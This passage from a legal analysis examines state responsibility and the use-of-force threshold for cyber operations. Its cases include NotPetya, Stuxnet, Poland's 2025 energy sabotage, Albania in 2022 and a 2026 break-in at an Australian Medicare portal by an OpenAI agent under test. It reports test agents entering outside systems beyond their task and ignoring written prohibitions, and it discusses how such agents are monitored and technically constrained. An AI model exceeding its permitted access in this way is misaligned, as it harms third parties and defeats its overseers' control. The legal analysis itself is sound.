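The Tehran judgment also shows that a state can be responsible without adopting a private act as its own. Iran broke international law on the first day, before Khomeini approved the seizure, because it had a duty to protect the embassy and did nothing. At that point, Iran was responsible only for its own failure, not for the students' act. An Australian claim against the United States would likewise have to rest on the duty of due diligence.

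### From minefields to networks

In October 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters, in the channel between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu, and more than forty sailors died. Britain sued, and the ICJ decided the *Corfu Channel* case in 1949 without finding out who had laid the mines. It held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had warned nobody. The ICJ said that every state has an obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts contrary to the rights of other states.

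Albania denied knowing about the minefield. The ICJ would not presume knowledge merely because the mines were in Albanian territory, but it let Britain rely on inference because a victim can seldom collect evidence inside another state. Albania had kept a close watch on the channel, and experts concluded that lookouts on the coast would have seen anyone laying mines there.

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* adapts this to hacking. Rule 6 requires a state not to allow its territory, or cyber infrastructure under its governmental control, to be used for operations that affect other states' rights and have serious adverse consequences for them. Rule 7 requires it to take all feasible measures to end such operations. The experts held that a state must act on what it knew and on what it should have known, which lawyers call constructive knowledge. Most rejected any general duty to prevent hacking before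 it starts or to monitor networks for it.

Governments disagree about whether this duty binds them in cyber operations. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, among others, accept that it does. They can point out that the ICJ stated the duty in general terms and did not limit it to mines or the sea. Britain, the United States, Israel and New Zealand are not persuaded that it has become law for cyber operations. The UN experts' 2015 report supports their position, because it listed the idea among its voluntary norms and said only that states "should not" knowingly let their territory be used for wrongful acts online. A voluntary norm can repeat a binding duty, so the wording does not settle the matter, but it counts against the view that the duty already existed.

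Australia's position falls between the two camps. Its published statement says that a state "should" take reasonable steps to end an internationally wrongful act coming from its territory if it is aware of the act and able to end it. Read literally, this would not help Australia here, because only states and other subjects of international law can commit an internationally wrongful act, and OpenAI is neither. The Tallinn experts avoided the problem by asking whether the operation would have been unlawful if the state where it began had carried it out.

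### The 2025 climate opinion

The ICJ's July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change gives supporters of a general duty a new argument. The judges held unanimously that customary law requires states to use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the environment. A state may therefore commit a wrongful act by failing to regulate private companies' emissions, because that failure is attributable to the state even though the emissions themselves are not.

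The environmental duty bears on hacking because the ICJ's earlier judgment in *Pulp Mills* (2010), a river dispute between Argentina and Uruguay, traced it back to *Corfu Channel*. If both rest on one general duty, due diligence is harder to dismiss as a special rule about minefields. The climate opinion also treats the duty as requiring states to act on a known risk, which is further than most of the Tallinn experts would go for cyber operations. Applied to AI, this would mean judging the United States on whether it had sensible rules for how companies test agents, not just on whether it knew about a particular break-in.

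But advisory opinions do not bind states, and this one is about the environment, where the duty rests on decades of treaties and state practice. A government that denies a cyber duty can accept the whole opinion and still reply that no comparable practice exists for networks. The opinion is a good argument for extending the duty to AI companies, but it is weak evidence that states have already done so.

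### Applying the elements to the Medicare portal

Even if the duty binds the United States, Australia would have trouble with every element.

The duty of due diligence applies only if the operation affects a right of the victim state. If an American intelligence agency had entered the portal and copied the same files, France and the African Union would call that a breach of sovereignty. States that require harm, including the United States, would not, because the portal kept working and the agent added only a test file. States that disagree about remote entry would therefore also disagree about whether due diligence applies.

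The harm has to be serious. The Tallinn experts set no threshold, but they excluded mere inconvenience and negligible expense. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the incident "relatively minor" but also unacceptable, according to Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026). The cost of the investigation might count towards the harm, but when Stone asked what it had been, including staff time and postponed work, nobody could tell him. Harm to the other Australian sites could be added, but there is no evidence that the agents damaged any of them.

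Knowledge is one element of the duty, and OpenAI itself did not know about the break-in until August, when it was already over. Washington could no longer have stopped it, but a warning could still have helped, because the portal's flaw stayed open until at least mid-September, when Services Australia confirmed it, and anyone else who found it could have used it. Albania's fault in 1946 was its failure to warn. If OpenAI had told the US government in August and the government had kept quiet for a month, Australia would have had a real grievance, though it would still have needed to show serious harm. Nobody has produced evidence that the government was told and kept quiet.

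In a more serious hypothetical case, an agent that an American company is testing gets into the system that pays Medicare benefits to patients and doctors, and starts corrupting its records. The company tells the US Commerce Department that evening and asks for time to check the facts. US officials tell nobody, while the agent continues for three days and payments stop across Australia.

| Element | Medicare portal, June 2026 | Invented payments case |
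|---|---|---|
| Affects a right of Australia | Disputed | Yes, if sovereignty is a rule, because the agent disrupts a government's social services |
| Serious harm | No | Yes |
| Knowledge in Washington | No evidence of any at the time | From the first evening |
| Feasible measures | A warning in August, if Washington knew | Order the company to stop the agent, and warn Canberra |
| Breach of due diligence | No | Yes, if the duty binds states in cyberspace |

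In the hypothetical case, the United States would be responsible for its three days of silence and inaction, but the break-in would still not be attributable to it.

### What Washington could see and do

The US government had more influence over AI developers in 2026 than its formal powers suggest. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes these steps and concludes that they amount to licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing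 requirement.

Commerce acted against Anthropic six days before OpenAI's agent entered the portal. A government that can take a company's best products off the market can presumably persuade another company to cut its test agents off from the internet. This was also technically possible, since OpenAI blocked live internet access in these research environments after the Hugging Face hack and gave its models stored copies of web pages instead. OpenAI said its improved monitoring would have caught the activity in Australia and alerted staff.

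These powers, however, apply too late. Early access and export controls cover models that a company has released or is about to release, but the agent in Australia ran on an internal model during an evaluation. An official who examined that model 30 days before its release might have seen it misbehave, but only after the break-in. Using export controls to regulate how a company runs tests in its own data centre would also need a different legal argument.

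The United States could not defend itself simply by saying that it lacked the legal power to act. During the American Civil War, British shipyards built and equipped warships for the Confederacy, including the *Alabama*, and Britain later argued that its laws had not let it do more to stop them. In 1872 an arbitral tribunal in Geneva rejected that argument and ordered Britain to pay the United States $15.5 million. The two governments had written the due diligence standard for the case into a treaty, so the award does not prove that customary international law already required it. The principle that a state cannot excuse itself by pointing to gaps in its own law is now firmly established, and the award could be used against the United States on that point.

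Most of the Tallinn experts thought a state only has to end an operation it knows about. On that view, American influence over AI companies is irrelevant to an unnoticed break-in like the one at the Medicare portal. If the duty starts earlier and requires reasonable regulation of a known risk, as the climate opinion does for emissions, that influence shows how much the United States could have done.

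### Can repeated incidents create knowledge?

A government may reasonably treat one break-in by a company's agents as an isolated event, but after learning of several it should expect more. This is the basis for arguing that the United States had constructive knowledge.

The order of events weakens the argument for June, because the Hugging Face hack and Anthropic's disclosure of its own three incidents both came in July. According to a *New York Times* report that Stone cites, OpenAI employees had warned months before the hack that the company was not monitoring its tests properly. The warnings count against OpenAI, but nothing indicates that they reached the government.

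The argument is much stronger from late July, by which time the US government and the public knew that agents under test at two American companies had broken into real organisations. In September OpenAI reported another incident, in which an agent had reached an outside chatbot despite the new controls, and it paused some work on its most capable models. An American official could hardly call a similar break-in in December unforeseeable.

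By then, though, Washington knew of a risk, while Albania had known of an actual minefield. Knowing of a risk can be enough to create some obligations. In the *Bosnian Genocide* case, the ICJ held that a state must act to prevent genocide once it learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious danger that it will happen. But that duty comes from a treaty that expressly requires prevention. Under the Tallinn rules, a run of earlier incidents would mainly help show that officials should have noticed a particular operation, for example because a victim had complained and nobody followed up.

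The kind of inference the ICJ used against Albania also creates an odd incentive. Albania lost because the court inferred what it knew from how closely it watched its coast. Similarly, the more access the US government has to AI companies, the easier it is to infer that it knew what their agents were doing, so a government that wants to avoid blame might ask to see less. The inference has a practical limit, since OpenAI itself needed weeks and a great deal of computing power to find incidents in its own records. Outsiders would also find it hard to judge what officials could see, because the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, as The Information reported in November 2026 (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

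### How Australia treated the break-in

Albanese spoke to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, before telling the public. He then announced a taskforce, a referral to a parliamentary committee, and urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence that the federal police should investigate. In his opening statement, he called the incident "obviously unacceptable" and did not mention the US government or international law (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026).

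On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of its rapid review, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). One was to consider requiring AI companies to report misaligned behaviour and hacking by agents within a set time. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* that a new regulator would follow. The government at first published only the recommendations. The contents page of the review, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, lists sections on reporting obligations, criminal offences and cooperation with AI firms, but none on sovereignty or the responsibility of other states.

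When Australia did look abroad, it asked for new rules. Albanese called for global standards when it emerged that agents had also targeted American government sites, The Queenslander reported in *PM boosts calls for global AI response after US hack* (2026). Australia also joined more than 20 countries in a call for AI to stay under human control, which the United States and China have not signed, according to Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business*.

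Australia had clear reasons to avoid making a legal accusation. The United States is its main ally, and Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, noted that the government wanted American AI companies to invest in the country. In *OpenAI's agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz told Hall that the two sides should be able to work the matter out because Australia wants OpenAI in the country. Australia also had a weak claim. Its restraint is therefore little evidence of whether it thinks due diligence is binding, although this is one more case in which a victim government could have invoked the duty and did not.

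### Suing or prosecuting the company instead

Many people would say that Australia was right to focus on OpenAI rather than the United States. OpenAI chose the test, the model and the internet connection, and it holds nearly all the evidence. A domestic case against it does not require proof that Washington knew anything, or that the harm was serious by the standards of international law. Such a case can lead to a fine or compensation, which a diplomatic protest rarely does. It also puts the cost on the party that can most easily prevent the next break-in. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, wanted Australia to prosecute, and said that OpenAI could have prevented the hacks simply by disconnecting the machine from the internet.

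Existing criminal law is poorly suited to intrusions by AI agents. Blaine Hattie, an Australian lawyer, told Information Age that the obvious offence is unauthorised access to restricted data, and that a prosecutor would have to prove intention or knowledge. An agent can have neither in law, and proving either against a company whose agent did something unexpected would be very difficult. Lack of intent could therefore defeat a domestic prosecution, even though it need not defeat a sovereignty claim between states.

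The review's recommendations include options for a "failure to prevent" offence, which would avoid this problem. Australia has had one for foreign bribery since 2024. A company is guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe abroad, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent this. If the offence covered AI agents, a prosecutor would have to prove the break-in, and the company would have to show that its controls were adequate. This is in substance a due diligence test, applied by a court that can compel the company to produce records. American law may also help hold OpenAI to account. California has sued the company over the risks that its agents allegedly pose to the public, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *USA*.

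The threat of domestic liability worked here partly because OpenAI had reported itself, had staff in Australia and wanted to do business there. It sent a senior executive to Australia to apologise, and told the committee that it would welcome mandatory reporting. A developer with no Australian staff or customers could ignore a summons, and its government could refuse to extradite anyone or hand over records. Courts generally do not enforce foreign criminal fines either, so the victim state would have to deal with the developer's government.

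The United States was in this position in the 1920s, when fumes from a privately owned smelter at Trail, British Columbia, were damaging farms across the border in Washington State. The farmers had little chance of an effective remedy in either country's courts. The two governments agreed to arbitrate, and Canada accepted responsibility by treaty and paid for the damage. The tribunal's final award in 1941 limited the principle to cases of "serious consequence" proved by clear and convincing evidence. A single break-in at a statistics portal would fall well short of that.

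A fine against OpenAI would also leave some disputes between states unresolved. It could not justify a countermeasure against the United States, such as Australian officials entering a server in California to shut down an agent that was still attacking. Australia could do that only if the United States had committed a wrongful act or if Australia could plead necessity. If a government agency had run the agent, as AISI did, domestic courts probably could not hear the case at all, because a foreign state can usually claim immunity for its agencies' official acts.

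## NotPetya, 2017: sabotage that spread on its own, and the use of force

The agent that OpenAI was testing in June 2026 left one small test file on an Australian server. NotPetya, a destructive program that attackers released in Ukraine in June 2017, also reached organisations that they had probably not meant to hit, and it cost those organisations billions of dollars. It contained no AI and only followed rules written in advance. It is still the clearest past case of automated harm spreading beyond its target, so it is a good test of when such harm amounts to a use of force.

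### How NotPetya got out of Ukraine

On 27 June 2017, the attackers sent out NotPetya as an update to MeDoc, accounting software that many Ukrainian businesses used for their taxes, according to Minárik's *NotPetya (2017)*, an entry in the Cyber Law Toolkit. It spread to other machines using EternalBlue, a method of breaking into Windows that the US National Security Agency had possibly developed and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had leaked. NotPetya encrypted hard drives irreversibly, so paying the bitcoin ransom did not help. The attackers had collected only about $10,000 by 4 July. The ransom demand was most likely a cover for sabotage.

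NotPetya was supposed to spread only inside the networks it entered, probably to keep it on its targets. That limit failed because multinational companies' internal networks cross borders. From offices in Ukraine, the program reached the worldwide systems of the Danish shipping company Maersk, the American drug maker Merck and others.

The usual estimate of the losses is more than $10 billion. Maersk alone lost $300 million, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). British and Australian ministers spoke only of hundreds of millions of pounds and dollars respectively, though the British figure covered only Europe. Nobody has published a full account of the losses, so the $10 billion is best treated as an order of magnitude. Minárik reports that 80 per cent of the affected systems were Ukrainian. Axios cites the security company ESET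 for the same percentage but describes it as a share of the damage, though a security company can count infections much more easily than losses.

The program interrupted banking, power, airports and the metro in Ukraine, according to the Australian Government's *Australia attributes NotPetya malware to Russia*. It also took the radiation monitoring system at the Chernobyl nuclear plant offline. No government reported any deaths.

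Britain blamed the Russian military for NotPetya on 15 February 2018, and the United States followed a few hours later. The White House called it "the most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history" and "reckless and indiscriminate". The UK Foreign Office, in *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks*, criticised its "indiscriminate design" and a "disregard for Ukrainian sovereignty". The remark about sovereignty was very unlikely to be a legal claim, because three months later Britain's attorney general said that sovereignty was not a separate rule of international law. Australia, Denmark, Estonia, Lithuania and Ukraine also blamed Russia, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. In June 2018 the United States sanctioned Russian organisations that it believed had helped.

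The Russian embassy in London said that the British accusation was "not backed by any evidence", according to TASS's *Russian embassy calls UK Foreign Office's accusations an attempt to demonize Russia* (2018). Russian companies, including the oil company Rosneft, were among the victims. That would be equally consistent with Russia being innocent and with Russia having lost control of its own program. None of the accusing governments called NotPetya a use of force.

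### Scale and effects

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans the use of force without defining it. Lawyers take their test from the *Nicaragua* case, in which the International Court of Justice used "scale and effects" to separate armed attacks from lesser uses of force, as the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Self defence* explains. The Tallinn experts applied the same phrase to the lower threshold, which is whether an operation is a use of force at all. Under their Rule 69, a cyber operation qualifies if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a conventional use of force.

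The rule is easy to apply in extreme cases, such as when hackers make two trains collide, because the result is the same as if they had blown up the track. It is harder to apply to a program that stops ten thousand companies from working, because no conventional weapon has quite that effect. In *Nicaragua*, the court held that arming and training rebels could be force but merely funding them was not, so force need not be destructive in itself. France went further for cyber operations, stating in 2019 that financing or training people to carry out cyberattacks against France could also be a use of force.

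For the cases in between, the Manual's commentary lists eight factors, which the experts meant as a guide to how governments are likely to judge an operation. They are not legal criteria, as the Netherlands points out in its own position.

| Factor, and what makes a finding of force more likely | NotPetya | Stuxnet |
|---|---|---|
| Severity: death, injury or physical destruction | Disputed. It destroyed data and stopped services, with no known injuries | High. It wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges |
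| Immediacy: the harm comes quickly | High. Companies lost their systems within hours | Low. The damage built up over months |
| Directness: few steps between the operation and the harm | High for the wiped computers, lower for late cargo and lost sales | High |
| Invasiveness: entry into secure or sensitive systems | Fairly high. It came through a trusted update, but mostly into ordinary firms | Very high. It entered a nuclear plant's isolated network |
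| Measurability: others can count the harm | Medium. Estimates run from hundreds of millions of dollars to over 10 billion | High |
| Military character: a link to military operations | Disputed. The alleged authors were soldiers, but the victims were mostly businesses | Disputed. Iran called the programme civilian |
| State involvement: a state is closely connected | High, if the accusations are right | High, if the press accounts are right |
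| Presumptive legality: the conduct is not of a kind that states may normally engage in | Disputed. States may apply economic pressure, but this was destruction | High. States have no general freedom to break machines abroad |

NotPetya was faster than Stuxnet and caused far greater financial losses, but lawyers are much more certain that Stuxnet was a use of force, because the factors do not have equal weight. Physical harm to people or property is enough by itself unless it is trivial, and the other seven factors matter mainly when there is no physical harm. The Tallinn experts agreed that Stuxnet was a use of force but disagreed over whether it was also an armed attack. In 2013 some of them thought the damage to the centrifuges made it one, unless the attackers could justify it as self-defence against an expected Iranian attack.

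Governments have been more cautious than the experts about calling a cyberattack a use of force. In its 2021 position, collected in the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Use of force*, Brazil said that no state was generally understood to have claimed that a cyberattack had broken the ban on the use of force. That includes Iran after Stuxnet.

### Is destroying data like breaking things, or like sanctions?

NotPetya's legal status depends mainly on the first row of the table. In 1945 the drafters of the Charter rejected a proposal to extend the ban beyond armed force, and states have since imposed enormous costs on one another through embargoes and asset freezes without anyone treating this as force. The Congressional Research Service's *Use of Force in Cyberspace* (2024) accordingly says that economic coercion or hardship does not qualify as a use of force. A $10 billion loss is therefore not force merely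 because of its size, since a successful trade embargo would then count as force too.

This is a good argument against counting financial losses as force, but a weaker one against counting NotPetya as force. A state that imposes an embargo refuses to trade, which it is normally free to do, whereas NotPetya made other people's computers unusable. If saboteurs had burned the company records of half of Ukraine, few lawyers would have compared it to an embargo, whatever the records were worth. The more useful question is therefore whether wiping a computer that can be set up again counts as destruction when deciding whether force was used. Someone who thinks that only physical breakage matters will say no, and on that view NotPetya was not a use of force, however large the losses.

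Several governments have moved towards treating a loss of function as a use of force. Norway's 2021 position comes closest to describing NotPetya. Under it, crypto viruses or other digital sabotage against power grids, telecommunications or the banking system may amount to force, and operations that cause widespread economic effects and destabilisation may too. The Netherlands cannot rule out that a "very serious financial or economic impact" would qualify, and France cannot rule out that operations without physical effects would. In 2023 Ireland included "significant impairment of functionality of critical infrastructure" among the effects that could qualify.

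Other states are more cautious. Italy calls the inclusion of mere loss of function "controversial". Israel refers to physical damage, injury and death but leaves room to reconsider. Finland thinks that the collapse of a country's financial system deserves further thought, and warns that any reading should respect the Charter's aim of preventing escalation. The United States looks at death, injury and significant destruction. It has a particular reason to be careful because it holds that any unlawful use of force allows armed self-defence, so accepting that wiping computers was force would mean accepting that a victim could respond with armed force.

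On Norway's reading, Ukraine had a reasonable case in 2017 because NotPetya hit banks, power companies and transport on the same day. Denmark's case would have been weaker, because a loss at one company, even a very large one, does not disrupt the working of the state.

Denmark would also have had to address the fact that Russia probably did not mean to hit it. Australia's position refers to the "intended or reasonably expected" consequences of an operation. Margulies (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, draws a stricter rule from the Tallinn Manual, under which a state lawfully defending itself against one country commits an unlawful use of force if its operation spills over, even unintentionally, onto another country's networks. Both approaches would probably give the same result for NotPetya, because anyone who releases a program that spreads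 through companies' internal networks should expect some of those networks to reach other countries.

### Sabotage of power systems since 2025

On 29 December 2025, in snow and frost, attackers struck more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a combined heat and power plant with almost half a million customers. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer incident response team, the attackers used a partially automated plan to damage controllers' built-in software and delete system files at the wind and solar sites. The grid operator lost contact with the sites and remote control of them, but they kept producing electricity. At the heat and power plant, security software blocked the program that would have destroyed the data.

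In August 2026 CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed an attack on another plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people. The attackers got in through a private mobile network whose settings let any connected device communicate with any other. They shut down a steam turbine and the system that treats the plant's water. Staff reacted quickly, and customers did not lose heat.

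Polish officials described the danger differently. The digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, called the attack Russian sabotage and said Poland had been "very close to a blackout", according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia nearly shut down Poland's power grid in December cyberattack, minister confirms* (2026). The Polish government's *Poland stops cyberattacks on energy infrastructure* (2026) reported no blackout or other negative consequences. The technical findings fit this calmer account better, since the wind and solar farms never stopped generating power.

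The evidence against Russia was also incomplete. CERT Polska found that the attackers' servers and routers overlapped heavily with those of a group that security companies call Berserk Bear or Dragonfly, among other names. Investigators had also considered another group, Sandworm, according to The Republic's *Poland faced a surge in cyberattacks in 2025*. When that article was published, Poland's secret services had not publicly named a culprit.

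CERT Polska compared the attacks to deliberate arson, but neither arson nor "sabotage" is a category in the Charter. Poland's own 2022 examples of force included "a permanent and significant damage of a power plant". A turbine that stops for a short time does not meet that description. The damaged controllers at 30 sites come closer, but they were at the farms' grid connection points, and the farms kept running.

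Poland could have made the bolder argument that blocked sabotage software can be a use of force. A missile that air defences shoot down is still a use of force, and it is not obvious why the software should be treated differently. CERT Polska says that the attackers meant to cut off heat to the big plant's customers, which could have killed people in a Polish winter. France would consider "the actual or intended effects" of an operation, and Australia also mentions intended consequences. Many other states' positions describe only harm that has happened. December 2025 was a good occasion for a government to say whether a failed attempt is enough, but Polish officials spoke only of sabotage.

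Five days later, parts of Caracas lost power while US forces captured the Venezuelan leader, Nicolás Maduro. President Trump credited "a certain expertise that we have", and many reports described a cyberattack. But CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* (2026) found photographs and videos of bullet holes and wrecked equipment at three or more substations, and the experts it consulted thought this damage alone could explain the blackout. The Pentagon has not confirmed that hackers caused it. RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity* notes that most governments do not disclose offensive cyber operations.

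Even a confirmed hack in Caracas would have shown little about whether a cyber operation that causes no physical damage can be a use of force. Soldiers with helicopters and heavy weapons were plainly using force there, and Germany, for example, treats a cyber operation that accompanies a physical attack as part of that attack. So governments have widened what they say could be force since 2017, but they have not applied the wider definition to an actual case.

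### "Attack" in the law of war

Once two states are at war, a separate body of law, the law of war, protects civilians. It counts any act of violence against the enemy as an attack, even a single shot, whereas an armed attack under the Charter must be grave. Attackers must follow its rules in every attack. These rules could apply to NotPetya in Ukraine, but not to the hacks in Poland, because Russia and Ukraine were already in an armed conflict in 2017 and Poland was at peace. Russia denied taking part in the fighting in eastern Ukraine.

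The Tallinn experts disagreed over whether an operation that only stops a system from working is an attack under Rule 92. Liivoja's survey for the Lieber Institute also lists a reading wider than counting loss of function, in which destroying data alone can be enough. NotPetya would clearly be an attack if either loss of function or loss of data counts. If the law requires injury, physical damage or the need for new parts, NotPetya mostly would not be an attack, because the owner of a wiped computer can usually reinstall everything on the same machine.

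Liivoja notes that Ukraine recently took the narrower position, under which an operation is an attack if it causes physical harm or leaves a system needing new parts. Much of NotPetya may not have been an attack on that reading, although Ukraine was its main victim. Ukraine is now at war and may want the same freedom for its own operations against Russian systems. France takes nearly the opposite view and counts any operation after which a system no longer provides its service, even temporarily, according to Articles of War's *When Red Lines Cross Blue Lines* (2026), an analysis of recent intrusions into Polish waterworks.

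This choice matters because the bans on indiscriminate and disproportionate harm apply only to attacks. In operations that fall short of an attack, armies must still take constant care to spare civilians, and they must respect hospitals at all times.

An attack is indiscriminate if it is not aimed at a specific military objective, or if the attacker uses a weapon that cannot be aimed at one or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. NotPetya would be indiscriminate under the first test alone, because the attackers sent it to the users of a tax program. Some of those users may have been military suppliers, but most were ordinary businesses.

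Stuxnet did much better, even though it also escaped and infected computers far from Iran. It did damage only where it found a particular Siemens control program and a particular arrangement of equipment, and it was set to stop spreading on a fixed date. At Natanz it showed the plant's staff normal readings while the centrifuges failed, as the Australian Army Research Centre describes. Its design limited where it could do harm, whereas NotPetya's limited only how it could spread. A program with Stuxnet's kind of limit can escape without hurting anybody, so if Iran and the attackers had been at war, Stuxnet would probably have been lawful in this respect.

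An attack on a military target is still unlawful if it is disproportionate, meaning that the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Death, injury and damage to civilian objects count as harm, but financial loss alone does not. On the narrow view of damage, most of the $10 billion in losses from NotPetya would not count.

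### Why adaptive code is harder to estimate

Attackers have to make the comparison in advance. A UN tribunal that tried a Bosnian Serb general over the siege of Sarajevo used the standard of a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position who makes reasonable use of the available information. Officers planning a bombing can work from the blast radius and a map, and Stuxnet's engineers could read every line of the code and test it on copies of the equipment.

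An AI agent has no equivalent of a blast radius, because it chooses its route after launch based on what it finds. Margulies describes other weaknesses of such systems: small changes in what they encounter can lead to quite different actions, their reasons may be impossible to explain, and people tend to trust them too much.

Testing gives only limited assurance that an agent will stay inside its assigned network. If it does so in all of 100 test runs, the true rate at which it leaves could still be as high as 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Even that limit assumes that the enemy's network resembles the test network. Agents acted against outsiders at very different rates in Anthropic's and the UK AI Security Institute's tests, which suggests that differences between networks matter a great deal.

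Margulies would make attackers take four kinds of precaution where feasible:

- mapping the enemy's networks beforehand
- having other systems watch the agent
- helping to repair damage afterwards, for example with a software fix
- regularly reviewing how the agent performs in the field

He regards the mapping as a duty, so a careful state would have to spy more. This makes sense for an enemy's depot, but it is harder to accept when the depot is connected to civilian companies, because the state would have to break into their systems too to learn how to spare them. A monitoring system is useful only if it doesn't miss the same things the agent does.

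The 1977 treaty that protects civilians in war requires its members to review the legality of new weapons. No state has publicly reviewed an AI cyber weapon, according to *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposes scoring such weapons from 0 to 1 on how well people can understand, predict, stop and audit them, and how much time people have to step in. Stuxnet scores 0.44, and Volt Typhoon, a hacking campaign that kept long-term access to American infrastructure, scores 0.66.

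They call their weights illustrative, and the result for Stuxnet is a little odd. It gets its lowest mark because its operators could hardly stop it, but the limits in its code probably protected civilians better than a stop button would have. Their emphasis on being able to stop the software makes more sense for an agent, because when nobody can write down in advance everything it may and may not do, it matters more that somebody can interrupt it.

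### An agent, a depot and eleven hospitals

In a hypothetical war, a colonel of state A wants to stop state B's main ammunition depot from issuing shells for two days while A's troops cross a river. The colonel launches an AI agent to disable the depot's network. The depot's defences hold, but the agent finds that a software supplier can connect to the depot for maintenance. It breaks into the supplier and uses the supplier's update system to send out a program that wipes computers. The depot stops issuing shells. Eleven hospitals that use the same supplier lose the systems they use to order blood and schedule operations, and four patients die.

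The colonel had to foresee only what a reasonable officer would have expected with the information available, not this exact route. After NotPetya, such an officer would know that an attack can spread through a software supplier. If the supplier's website listed hospitals among its customers, the danger to hospitals was also foreseeable, because the colonel could have found this out in a few minutes.

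The colonel should also have known that agents sometimes ignore written prohibitions, as the British institute's follow-up experiments had shown. An order to stay inside the depot is therefore a poor safeguard, though better than none. The colonel's staff could have set a stronger, technical limit, enforced outside the model, that let the agent wipe only computers carrying the depot's identifiers, much as Stuxnet checked for its target. The hospitals would then have kept working even after the agent reached the supplier.

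Suppose tests had shown a 2 per cent chance that the agent would leave the depot's network. A 2 per cent chance of several deaths would probably not be excessive compared with the advantage of a river crossing that could decide a campaign, so the attack could pass the proportionality test. The colonel might still have broken the law, because attackers must take all feasible precautions to minimise civilian harm even when the expected harm is not excessive, and leaving out an available technical limit is hard to defend.

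| What the colonel knew and did | Likely result in the law of war |
|---|---|
| Restricted the agent to the depot's addresses. The link to the supplier was secret and nobody could reasonably have found it | Lawful, although patients died |
| Could easily have learned of the link and the hospitals, and relied on a written instruction | Failure to take feasible precautions |
| Used an agent that copies itself to any machine in reach and that nobody can stop | Indiscriminate, even if no hospital loses a computer |
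| Saw the agent enter the supplier, knew about the hospitals, and let it continue | Failure to suspend the attack, and possibly a war crime if the expected harm was clearly excessive |

Under every definition, the operation would be an attack if it were expected to cause deaths in hospitals. Under the narrow definition that some governments use, wiping the depot's computers would not be an attack by itself, so the colonel might think that the rules on proportionality and precautions did not apply. The colonel therefore has to estimate the harm to civilians before knowing which rules apply. Failing to make that estimate is no defence, because the test is what a reasonable officer would have expected.

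The estimate changes again if A's headquarters uses the same agent against fifty depots. Each colonel sees a 2 per cent risk and may reasonably accept it, but if the operations do not affect one another, the chance that at least one of the fifty agents gets out is about 64 per cent. Lawyers often allow a commander to count the military advantage of an operation as a whole, not just that of each strike. If headquarters counts the advantage of disabling all fifty depots, it should also have to count the expected harm from all fifty launches.

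## Albania, 2022: many small attacks and the limits on a reply

The governments that blamed Russia for NotPetya replied with public statements, and the United States also imposed sanctions. Albania, a NATO member, went further after hackers attacked its government's computer systems on 15 July 2022. Officials took public services offline while technicians dealt with the attack. The shutdown was very disruptive because Albania had recently moved most of those services to a single website, e-Albania.

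A group calling itself HomeLand Justice claimed responsibility. Its members said they were Albanians, angry that the country had taken in about 3,000 members of the Mojahedin-e Khalq, an exiled Iranian opposition movement, according to The Cipher Brief's *Iranian Backed Attacks on Albania Highlights Need for Cyber Capacity*. On 7 September Prime Minister Edi Rama blamed Iran, saying that investigators, helped by Microsoft and the FBI, had "indisputable" evidence against four groups backed by the Iranian government. One of the four had earlier attacked targets in Israel, Saudi Arabia and four other countries, according to The Iran Primer, a website of the US Institute of Peace. Iran denied involvement.

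Rama cut diplomatic relations the same day and gave Iran's embassy staff 24 hours to leave. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Albania Cuts Diplomatic Ties with Iran over July Cyberattack* (2022) called this the first known case of a country breaking off relations over a cyberattack. *Iran's Balkan front* (Zaimi, 2022) reports that Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Nasser Kanaani, called the decision "unfounded".

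### Why Albania cut ties instead of calling on NATO

Rama later said that his government had considered invoking Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, according to a Politico report cited in *Albania weighed invoking NATO's Article 5 over Iranian cyberattack* (Dissent, 2022). Article 5 treats an armed attack on one member as an attack on all, and leaves each ally to decide what help to give. NATO has invoked it only once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

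Albania would have struggled to show an armed attack. No deaths were reported, and according to SecureWorld (2022), Rama said the hackers had failed in their purpose and done minimal damage compared with what they could have done. He could have argued, as Poland could have three years later, that a failed attempt to destroy something should count. But the hackers had targeted government data and websites, and states disagree about whether even successfully destroying data is a use of force. Marta Stroppa, a researcher writing for the CCDCOE, found in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations* that no state or international organisation had publicly called any cyber operation an armed attack.

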